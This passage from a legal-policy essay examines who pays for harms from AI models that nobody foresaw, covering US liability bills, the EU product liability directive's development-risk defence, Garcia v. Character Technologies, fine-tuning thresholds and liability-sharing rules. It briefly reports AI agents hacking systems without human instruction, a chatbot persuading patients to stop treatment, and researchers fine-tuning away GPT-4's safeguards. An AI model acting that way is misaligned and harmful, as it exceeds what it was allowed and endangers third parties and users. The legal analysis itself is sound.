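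The bill also has a separate rule for developers that publish their models' weights, who would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. Another clause makes developers liable for "all" catastrophic harm that their models cause, so a court would have to reconcile the two. Courts usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one. If a court did so here, only developers that publish their weights could escape liability by proving that nobody foresaw the harm. That would give developers another reason to publish weights, which can't be undone.

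Congress has concentrated on hacking. It is unclear whether the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a company whose agent broke into a system without human instructions. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) raise this question about the July incidents in *AI Gone Rogue*. Lawmakers wrote hacking laws for human offenders, and the need to prove intent could limit their use against AI companies, as the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September.

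On 1 October, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend that law. The journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate rules for developers and for operators, the people or companies that run agents. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

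Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), published as the senators announced the bill, describes the developer's liability as covering "reckless design". Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, whereas a company can fail the "should have known" test without having thought about the risk at all.

Under the first description, the bill is close to ordinary negligence. To be liable, a developer would need to have foreseen only that its agent could hack, not the victim or the method of attack. Few developers of advanced agents could deny knowing this after the summer of 2026. A developer would not be liable if no reasonable test would have revealed its agent's hacking ability. The bill also would not apply to harms that don't involve hacking, such as Kumma's advice about matches. Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and make AI developers strictly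 liable.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. It aims to clarify developers' liability for harm done by their AI agents and to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help a victim like Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's tests. But the victim may still lose if the harm was unforeseeable, unless Congress also relaxes the foreseeability requirement.

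The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February, takes the opposite approach. As introduced, the bill would excuse a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that published both would almost never pay for a harm nobody foresaw, because it can't intend or consciously ignore a risk it has never thought of.

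## Product liability and the defence that nobody could have known

A victim who can't prove that a developer was careless may still be able to prove that its model was defective. Product liability cases focus more on the product than on its maker's conduct, which should help victims of harms nobody foresaw. But most tests for a defect depend on foresight at some point, and in most EU countries a maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect.

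### Defects in a product without a purpose

Under the consumer-expectations test, which many American courts use, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. In *Soule v General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court reserved the test for cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safely the product should have performed. They know, for example, that a new gate latch shouldn't snap. Kumma is probably such a case too, because any parent knows what a teddy bear shouldn't tell a child. The test probably doesn't fit GPT-4o on its own. Users know that chatbots make mistakes, but few know on which subjects, or how often to expect an error such as a wrong drug dose.

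Other courts follow the *Restatement (Third)* and require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions a day about medicines, and 100 of the answers are dangerous. A stricter filter would stop 90 of those but also block 50,000 harmless answers. The filter is clearly a reasonable alternative for a children's toy, which has no need to discuss medicines, but it might do more harm than good in a service that nurses rely on. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a court can't decide whether the filter is reasonable without picking one.

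The victim must also show that a safer alternative was available when the developer released the model. If nobody knows how to remove an ability, the victim may be unable to show this. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that AI systems can change after release, so there may be no fixed design to examine. Victims will often have a stronger case if they criticise the product around the model, such as its lack of age checks or filters.

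Victims have another option in California. Under *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers, and the jury may judge this with hindsight. If California's courts treat a model as a product, its developer could in theory be liable for a danger nobody knew about at release.

A product can also be defective because the maker failed to warn of a danger. In the asbestos case *Beshada v Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's Supreme Court applied this rule even to dangers that nobody could have known about. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the same court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. American courts now generally require warnings only about risks that the maker knew or could have known about. A developer could warn users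 that its model may have undiscovered abilities, but they wouldn't know what to do differently.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within months and withdrew from his family and friends. Some of his conversations with the characters were sexual. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

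In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, so she allowed product claims over the app's design but not over the ideas or expressions it conveyed. The design claims could cover the app's failure to check users' ages, its characters' human mannerisms and the lack of any way to block indecent content.

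The judge also allowed claims for negligence and failure to warn, and a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

She left open whether a chatbot's output is speech that the First Amendment protects. The companies had compared their characters to those in video games, which do have protection, but she thought they hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. At that stage of the case, she was "not prepared" to hold that they are.

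No higher court will answer these questions in Garcia's case, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give families false hope, though he also thought such lawsuits might destroy the AI industry.

*Garcia* does little for victims of unforeseen harm, because the judge relied on allegations that the risk had been foreseen when she found that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. The complaint alleged, for example, that Google's own employees had worried about users reading too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

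Her distinction between an app and its ideas is also hard to apply when the answer itself is dangerous. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom does much the same damage, but courts could reasonably treat it differently because its developer trained the system that composed the answer, whereas the publisher only printed what others had written.

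### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classes software as a product and applies to products first sold or put to use in the EU after 8 December 2026. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. An older model may come under the new rules if its developer updates or substantially modifies it after that date, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

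A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges must consider its foreseeable use, any ability it has to learn after release, and the particular needs of its intended users. For a talking toy, the needs of children would weigh heavily towards a finding that it is defective.

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, which resembles the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan wants for American negligence cases. If the evidence is too technical for the victim to prove the case fully, the victim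 may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A court also presumes a defect when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A developer that skipped the evaluations the AI Act requires might therefore have to prove that its model was safe. The victim would first have to persuade the court that the evaluation requirement is such a rule.

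The power to demand evidence gives companies more reason to worry that their audit records will be used against them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that in many EU countries, legal privilege doesn't cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. But keeping few records is also risky, because a developer may need them to rebut a presumption.

Makers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. A software maker can't use this defence if the defect came from an update, or from a missing safety update, while the software was still within its control. "Control" includes being able to supply updates, so a developer controls any model it runs on its own servers.

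The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Victims will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), and the directive wouldn't help them recover the money.

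It would not have helped Hugging Face either, because only natural persons can claim and Hugging Face is a company. OpenAI also had not put its experimental models on the market, and testing them outside the EU would not count as putting them into service there.

### A harmful ability found after release

The directive keeps the development-risk defence, which protects a company that proves the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a chatbot in Germany in January 2027 and runs it on its own servers. In February the chatbot persuades a man to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, and he has a stroke. In June researchers discover that the model is very good at talking patients out of their treatment, something nobody had tested for. In July, before the developer has fixed the problem, a woman has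 a stroke in the same way.

1. Both strokes are personal injuries, so the directive covers them.
2. Both victims can probably prove a defect. People foreseeably ask chatbots about their health, and they are entitled to expect one not to talk them out of necessary treatment.
3. The developer can't escape by arguing that the ability came from an update in late January, because the model was within its control.
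4. The burden now moves to the developer, which must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. Its own ignorance is not enough.
5. For the woman, the defence fails. The developer still controlled the model in July, and researchers had already found the ability.
6. For the man, the court has to decide what anyone could have discovered by February. The wording refers to the time of release "or" the period of control, so his lawyers might argue that even the June discovery counts. A court seems more likely to stop at the date of his injury, since the developer could not have acted on later knowledge.

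If the developer had published the weights instead, it would argue that its control ended in January and that later discoveries don't matter. The woman could answer that the developer could still supply an updated version. The directive's definition of control partly supports her, but courts have not yet interpreted it.

### Whether an audit defeats the defence

The man's case depends on what "could be discovered" means. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar words in the previous directive, from 1985. It held that the test is the most advanced knowledge in existence, provided that the knowledge was accessible, regardless of what the maker knew or what its industry usually did. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, the court's Advocate General had described research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European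 manufacturer could hardly have found. AI researchers mostly publish online and in English, so a developer will seldom have that excuse, though it might apply to a testing method that a rival had kept secret.

The defence should therefore fail if an audit could have found the ability, even if nobody carried one out. This is stricter than a duty to test under negligence, because the defence ignores what the audit would cost. If an audit would cost far more than the harm it would prevent, no reasonable developer would pay for it, but the defect would still be discoverable.

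Under the directive, a developer may be liable for a flaw even if an audit would probably have missed it. If a developer skips an audit that had a 40% chance of finding a flaw, a negligence claim may fail because the audit would probably not have found it. Under the directive, the 40% chance suggests that someone could have discovered the flaw, and the developer has to prove that nobody could have.

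Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers a known risk that nobody can detect in a particular case. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first they had no test to show which. The judge refused the defence because the risk was known. Two years earlier, a Dutch court had accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV that existing tests could not detect. On the English approach, a developer could never use the defence when a chatbot invents a drug dose, because chatbots are known to make things up. The defence would cover only kinds of defect that nobody knew about.

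These cases don't address the situation of the persuasive chatbot. Researchers could have found its ability to persuade in February with ordinary methods, by having it talk to volunteers about their medicines, but nobody had thought to. The man would argue that a defect is discoverable if a known method would have revealed it. The developer would answer that a model can do countless things, and that a known method is no use until someone knows what to test for.

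The man has the better argument, because researchers have studied persuasion by language models for years and health is an obvious subject to try. A developer would have a stronger defence if finding the ability required a technique nobody had invented. In cases between these two, a court that excused every ability nobody had thought to test for would give developers a very wide defence and make liability depend on testers' imagination. The directive refers to what existing knowledge allowed people to discover, so the defence seems to require more than showing that nobody thought to look.

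The defence rewards auditing only indirectly. A developer that commissioned the best available audit and let the auditors explore freely has good evidence that the defect was undiscoverable, but it still loses if the victim's expert can name an accessible method that would have found the defect. A developer gains nothing by skipping the audit, because its own ignorance is irrelevant. Unfortunately, a developer that publishes a better auditing method weakens the defence for its own later models, because the method adds to the state of knowledge.

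### Differences between countries

The man's case could end differently in another country. The European Union lets member states keep existing laws that remove the defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, according to Reed Smith, so he could win there without any argument about what was discoverable. Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

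States can also pass new laws that remove the defence, but only for specific categories of product. They must justify the change on public interest grounds, show that it goes no further than necessary, and give the Commission up to six months to issue an opinion. A government could try this for general-purpose models, arguing that the defence would excuse developers from liability for harm caused by the models' hidden abilities.

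Many states will miss the deadline for putting the directive into national law, which is also 9 December. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve more had drafts. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

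The delay matters to victims because they generally can't rely on a directive to sue a private party until national law implements it. Until then, courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who suffers a loss because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

### The rules Europe withdrew

The Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over AI under national negligence rules. It would have let a victim who proved that a company had breached a duty of care ask the court to presume that the breach caused what the AI system did. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

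The incidents of 2026 revived the argument. On 22 October, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability rules in the European Parliament (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development, and said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei has also discussed the case for new rules with Jahangir.

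Kokalari's reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the AI Act lets regulators fine a developer but doesn't compensate the people its models harm. Simply reviving the old proposal would not make developers pay for harms nobody could foresee, since victims would still have to prove fault. The proposal would do more for a victim like Hugging Face, which can't use the product directive. Van Sparrentak's version would go further if it imposed strict liability for tests.

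### Two American bills

Two American proposals would treat AI as a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it. It would create a federal right to sue over AI systems of all kinds. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures that covers only the most capable models.

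| Issue | AI LEAD Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour | Part of the product's design | Part of the product, whether or not anyone foresaw it, and no defence |
| Defective design | The victim must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks | The state's existing test, together with the quality of the developer's controls, safety measures and testing |
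| Failure to warn | The victim must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it | The developer must have known of the risk, or have had reason to |
| Strict liability | Yes, for a defect that is unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse | Only where the state's product law is already strict |
| State of the art | Relevant to what the developer should have warned about | Relevant, but following it doesn't by itself excuse a developer that fell short of the bill's safety practices |
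| Missing test records | No special rule | The court may assume that they would have hurt the developer |

In the persuasive chatbot example, the man who had the February stroke would struggle with an ordinary design claim under the *AI LEAD Act*, because he would have to show that the risk was foreseeable. The strict-liability clause suits him better because it requires a foreseeable use, such as asking about blood pressure, but doesn't expressly require a foreseeable risk. It also applies even if the developer took "all possible care". The developer would reply that "defective" must mean the same thing throughout the bill, so the man would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable. The wording of the clause favours the man, but a court could rule for either side.

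Under the Future of Life Institute bill, the developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody foresaw the chatbot's advice. The man would still have to prove a defect under his own state's law. In a state that follows the *Restatement (Third)*, he would have to show that this kind of danger was foreseeable, though the bill would excuse him from proving that anyone foresaw the particular answer. He would have a better chance in California, where a jury may use hindsight.

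Neither bill contains Europe's development-risk defence. The *AI LEAD Act* uses a similar test for warnings, based on the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the victim has to prove that the risk was foreseeable. In Europe, the company has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. The burden of proof may decide a case about a harm that nobody understood beforehand.

Both bills would give developers a reason to look for unknown abilities. The *AI LEAD Act* counts testing and auditing as part of a product's design, so a developer that audits carelessly could be liable for a careless design. Under the model bill, which is more specific, courts would consider whether testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence, and whether the developer had a process for identifying "emergent capabilities". The model bill would also require developers to keep their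 test results for at least six years, so they could not protect themselves by discarding an unfavourable audit.

Opponents of the AI LEAD Act argue that it would hold back innovation and that unclear liability would deter start-ups, according to the UIC Law Library. The second objection has some force for unforeseen harms, since it is unclear whether the strict-liability clause covers them. Congress could fix that by stating whether a developer is liable for a defect that no available test would have revealed.

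## Dividing responsibility among developer, modifier, deployer and user

When several companies have shaped a model's behavior, a court that finds the model defective must still decide which of them pays. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but that few precedents establish who must pay for damage caused by a rogue agent.

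### Control, knowledge, benefit and ability to pay

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, would divide duties according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who has the skill and resources to act. Victims also care about who can pay, since they would recover little from a bankrupt company.

These principles can place responsibility on different parties. Suppose a large developer publishes a model's weights for free. A three-person start-up fine-tunes the model on repair manuals and sells it to a housing company, which puts it in an app for tenants. One tenant follows the app's instructions for relighting a boiler, and the explosion injures a neighbour.

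- The housing company had the most control. It could have limited the app to harmless repairs or switched it off, while the developer could do neither.
- The start-up had the most knowledge, because it had trained the model to stop telling people to call an engineer.
- The housing company benefited most, saving $3 million a year on repair visits. The developer earned nothing.
- Only the developer can pay. The start-up has no assets and the housing company is deep in debt.

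The duty to test should depend more on control and knowledge than on ability to pay, because a rich company without access to the model can't find its harms. Ability to pay matters more for compensation. But if courts relied on it alone, they would make the developer pay for an accident it had little to do with, and the modifier, deployer and user would have less reason to be careful.

If nobody foresaw the explosion, the start-up was probably the least-cost avoider, because it could have tested its model with fifty questions about boilers in an afternoon.

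The tenant's responsibility is probably small, since he trusted an app from his landlord. Someone who uses a model to commit a crime is far more to blame, and courts sometimes excuse the other parties unless they should have expected the crime. Users' share of responsibility for what they tell an agent to do is also unsettled, as a researcher at the Center for a New American Security told Eastland.

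### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to "providers", so a modifier needs to know whether it has become one. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT. They think the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results.

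Article 25 doesn't mention changes to a general-purpose model, and the Act's preamble says only that a modifier's duties should be limited to its modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

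The threshold is very high for the largest models. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, a modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to cross it, which is twice the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model poses a systemic risk. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

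In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Modifiers that become providers need to document only their changes and the new training data. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that more modifiers may become providers in future. Companies now spend heavily on training after the initial stage. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that such work may have taken 40% of the computing power for OpenAI's o1 model. A modifier that did that much extra training would have used two-thirds as much computing power as the earlier stages used, well over the limit.

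### Small changes with large effects

The main criticism of the threshold is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. But in research the paper cites, most techniques for improving a finished model raised its test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

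Removing safeguards is also inexpensive. Researchers secretly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface to act on harmful instructions. Modifiers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when they train it on harmless data.

Responsibility for changes below the threshold is also unclear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as leaving the original provider responsible for compliance, even for changes it didn't make, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg object that the original developer often won't know about the fine-tuning. In their example, a company trains a powerful model on hate speech. If neither the company nor the original developer were responsible for the result, nobody would have to test it.

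The Commission's approach has practical advantages. In 2025 the Hugging Face platform reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and no regulator could examine them all. A small company can also estimate how much computing power it will use before it starts, whereas judging a model's dangers takes expertise. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of modified models causing harm, though this may be because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

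Critics have suggested two ways to catch dangerous changes without regulating every modifier. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third test but add a short, structured analysis of who could get hurt and how. A modifier that found a major risk would become a provider, however little computing power it had used. Williams and colleagues would impose duties on a modifier of an already regulated model if it knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable. The modifier would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk too far or that it had dealt with the problem.

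Neither test works well for harms nobody foresees. The analysis finds only dangers that someone thinks of, and a modifier who weakens a safeguard by accident hasn't altered it knowingly. Hacker and Holweg also recommend comparing the model's results on the same tests before and after modification. This seems more useful because it can reveal that a safeguard has stopped working even if the modifier had no reason to suspect it. In the boiler case, the start-up might have noticed from such a comparison that its version had stopped recommending engineers.

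The threshold may change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer answers from the Commission, under which duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system.

### The modifier's liability

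The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so they don't determine who compensates a victim. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market. It can avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial modification" should mean the same in both laws. This would be simpler for companies, but adopting the one-third threshold along with the definition would be a mistake. The start-up could then say that it had used too little computing power to count as a manufacturer of the boiler model, although its fine-tuning made the model dangerous. Hacker and Holweg avoid this result by also including risk in their test.

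One proposal for dividing liability between a developer and a modifier is to compare how often the original and modified models give the harmful answer. If the original doesn't give it at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier would be liable. If the original does and the modifier made the problem worse, each could be liable for the whole loss. For example, the original might give dangerous advice about boilers in 2 of 10,000 answers and the modified version in 150.

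Comparing the original model with the modified one can mislead a court when the modification uncovers a hidden ability. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for dangerous instructions without removing its ability to give them. The original model then refuses these requests when tested, and the modifier who removed the refusals appears to be the only cause of the harm. But the developer created the ability and may have known how easily someone could remove the refusals. A court should therefore also ask what a careful developer would have learned by fine-tuning the model before release.

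The comparison is impossible if nobody has kept the original model. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary archive where developers would deposit reference copies. If a developer had not deposited one, a new law could presume that its original model was at fault until the developer proved otherwise. The developer could show its evidence in confidence to a neutral third party, without publishing the model.

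### Models the developer can't take back

Regulators could require developers to screen customers and limit how those customers modify a model. Williams and colleagues point out that many such measures are impractical for open-weight models, whose developers can't see or recall later versions.

Teichmann argues that once a developer has lost control, the burden should shift to whoever takes the model and deploys it. That makes sense for checks on a particular product, such as whether a repair app gives safe advice about gas. It is less convincing for dangers in the model itself, because the developer chose to give up control and could have tested the model first. It could have tried to strip out the safeguards as a hostile modifier would, and left a margin of safety for improvements that others might make. (Strict liability would make publication riskier still for the developer.)

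The AI Act only partly follows the control principle. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare some of the usual documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so their developers must evaluate them and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights.

A developer can try to avoid the EU's AI Act by clearly forbidding use of its model there. Suppose a small toymaker outside Europe ignores this, builds the model into a talking bear and sells the bear in Germany. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the toymaker counts as the provider of both the model and the toy. If the model has systemic risk, the toymaker would then be responsible for evaluating it, despite not having trained it.

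European product liability law exempts non-commercial open-source software, but a deployer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable if the software is defective. The deployer may have nobody to recover its losses from, so it should test a free model more carefully than one it pays for.

### What the contracts say

Companies along the chain often try to settle in advance who will bear a loss. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their models "as is", with no promise of quality or accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damages. Most also capped what they would pay at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid.

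A contractual cap on liability doesn't bind a victim who never agreed to it, but it can affect which company finally bears the loss. Suppose the housing company paid a developer $5,000 for access to a model, and the neighbour won $10 million from the housing company. If the contract capped the developer's liability at that price, the housing company could recover at most $5,000 from the developer under the contract.

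An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, so if the neighbour sued the developer and won, the developer could make the housing company pay. Anthropic had the broadest indemnity of the five in 2023. Businesses that used its models through its API had to cover it against essentially any resulting claim, even if they had followed its terms. These terms are three years old, and companies often revise such documents.

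Contracts that require the deployer to indemnify the developer weaken the developer's reason to audit and strengthen the deployer's. This can make sense if the deployer knows far more about its own use, as a hospital does. It makes much less sense for harm from an ability hidden in the model, because the deployer can't see the developer's test results. A small customer also usually can't negotiate better terms, and the indemnity is worthless to the developer if the deployer goes bankrupt.

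The AI LEAD Act, the US Senate bill that would treat AI as a product, would void contract terms in which a developer "unreasonably limits liability" to a deployer. It would also void terms that waive rights or rule out particular courts or procedures, and similar terms imposed on consumers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* repeats the word "unreasonably" without defining it, so courts would have to decide whether, for example, a $5,000 cap is reasonable for a $10 million loss.

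The bill's ban on these terms doesn't mention indemnities. A developer could argue that an indemnity doesn't limit its liability, because the victim can still collect the full sum from the developer. The deployer would answer that the developer still escapes the loss, because the deployer has to reimburse it. If Congress wants developers to keep a financial reason to look for hidden dangers, it should state whether the ban covers indemnities.

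Under the EU's product liability directive, no contract can limit what a company owes an injured person, but companies can largely agree among themselves who will bear the cost.

### How a deployer could leave the case

The AI LEAD Act would put the developer first in line to pay. A court would have to dismiss the deployer from a case under the Act, if the deployer asked, when three conditions held:

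1. The developer is already a party, and the court has power over it.
2. The developer can pay any likely judgment.
3. The deployer did not substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it.

If the victim can't bring the developer to court, or the developer is insolvent, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. It can then try to recover the money from the developer.

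This would spare a small business from defending a lawsuit over a model it merely bought. It would also give deployers a reason to choose developers that are solvent and within reach of American courts. A deployer that used a downloaded model from an unknown developer could have to pay for the model's defects, so it would have good reason to test the model.

But the rule takes little account of ordinary carelessness by the deployer. Suppose the housing company never tested its app, but didn't modify the model or intentionally misuse it. The company could leave the case as soon as the neighbour sued a wealthy developer. If a jury then found that the model was not defective and the developer had been careful, the neighbour would recover nothing under the Act. The neighbour might still sue the housing company for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

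Who is liable would depend largely on what counts as a substantial modification. Under the bill, a change counts only if it is deliberate, it alters the system's purpose, function or design, and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service has presumably authorised most ordinary fine-tuning, so its fine-tuning customers would often avoid liability. Developers could respond by forbidding a long list of changes.

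FoloToy's position under the bill is uncertain too. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs or produces an AI system, including one built into other hardware. A court could therefore treat FoloToy as the developer of the Kumma bear, in which case it couldn't use the deployer's exit.

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The duty is limited to foreseeable harm, so a victim would still have difficulty suing over a danger nobody had anticipated.

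### One solvent defendant

Even after a court has divided the blame, the victim may not collect the full sum. Suppose the housing company had used a developer's model directly, with no start-up involved, and the neighbour lost $10 million. A jury finds the developer 60% at fault, the housing company 30% and the tenant 10%, but neither the housing company nor the tenant can pay anything.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the developer pays $6 million and the neighbour bears the other $4 million. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect all $10 million from the developer. The developer may then claim $3 million from the housing company and $1 million from the tenant, but it will get nothing from either.

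American states differ on which rule to use, and some mix them. In California negligence cases, liability is joint for economic losses such as medical bills but several for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. If the neighbour had $6 million of economic losses and $4 million of non-economic losses, the developer would pay $6 million plus 60% of $4 million, or $8.4 million. The EU's product liability directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same damage.

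Joint liability can make a defendant pay far more than its share of the fault. In *Walt Disney World v Wood* (1987), a woman was injured on a driving attraction when her fiancé rammed her vehicle. The jury found him 85% responsible, her 14% and Disney 1%. The Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of the damages. Florida's legislature later largely abolished joint liability.

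The choice of rule can change how closely a developer watches its customers. Suppose the explosion had a 10% chance of happening and the developer could have prevented it with an $800,000 audit of what its customers do with the model. The audit would be worth doing because it would avoid an expected loss of $1 million. Under several liability, though, it would save the developer only $600,000 in expected damages, so the developer would skip it. Under joint liability, the developer would save the full $1 million and would carry out the audit.

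Several liability also gives the developer a reason to avoid learning how customers use its model. If it audits them and finds a risky use but fails to stop it, a jury may raise its share of the blame from 60% to 80%. Under several liability, that would raise what it owes from $6 million to $8 million. Under joint liability, it would owe the full $10 million either way, because nobody else can pay.

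The housing company might choose not to test its app under either rule. Suppose it had $200,000 left before the accident, and a $50,000 test would have found the fault. A 10% chance of losing $200,000 is an expected loss of only $20,000, less than the price of the test. The test would be well worth the money to the developer, which could make it a condition of access or even pay for it, and it would be far cheaper than the $800,000 audit. The developer has a reason to insist on the test under both rules, but a stronger one when it must also cover its customers' shares.

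A deployer with enough money has good reason to test its app under either rule. With a 30% share, its expected loss is $300,000, six times the cost of the test. Joint liability increases that loss only if others can't pay. If the developer were bankrupt or unknown, the deployer's bill could rise from $3 million to $10 million. By contrast, if the deployer could leave the case under the AI LEAD Act, testing would not reduce its liability under that Act.

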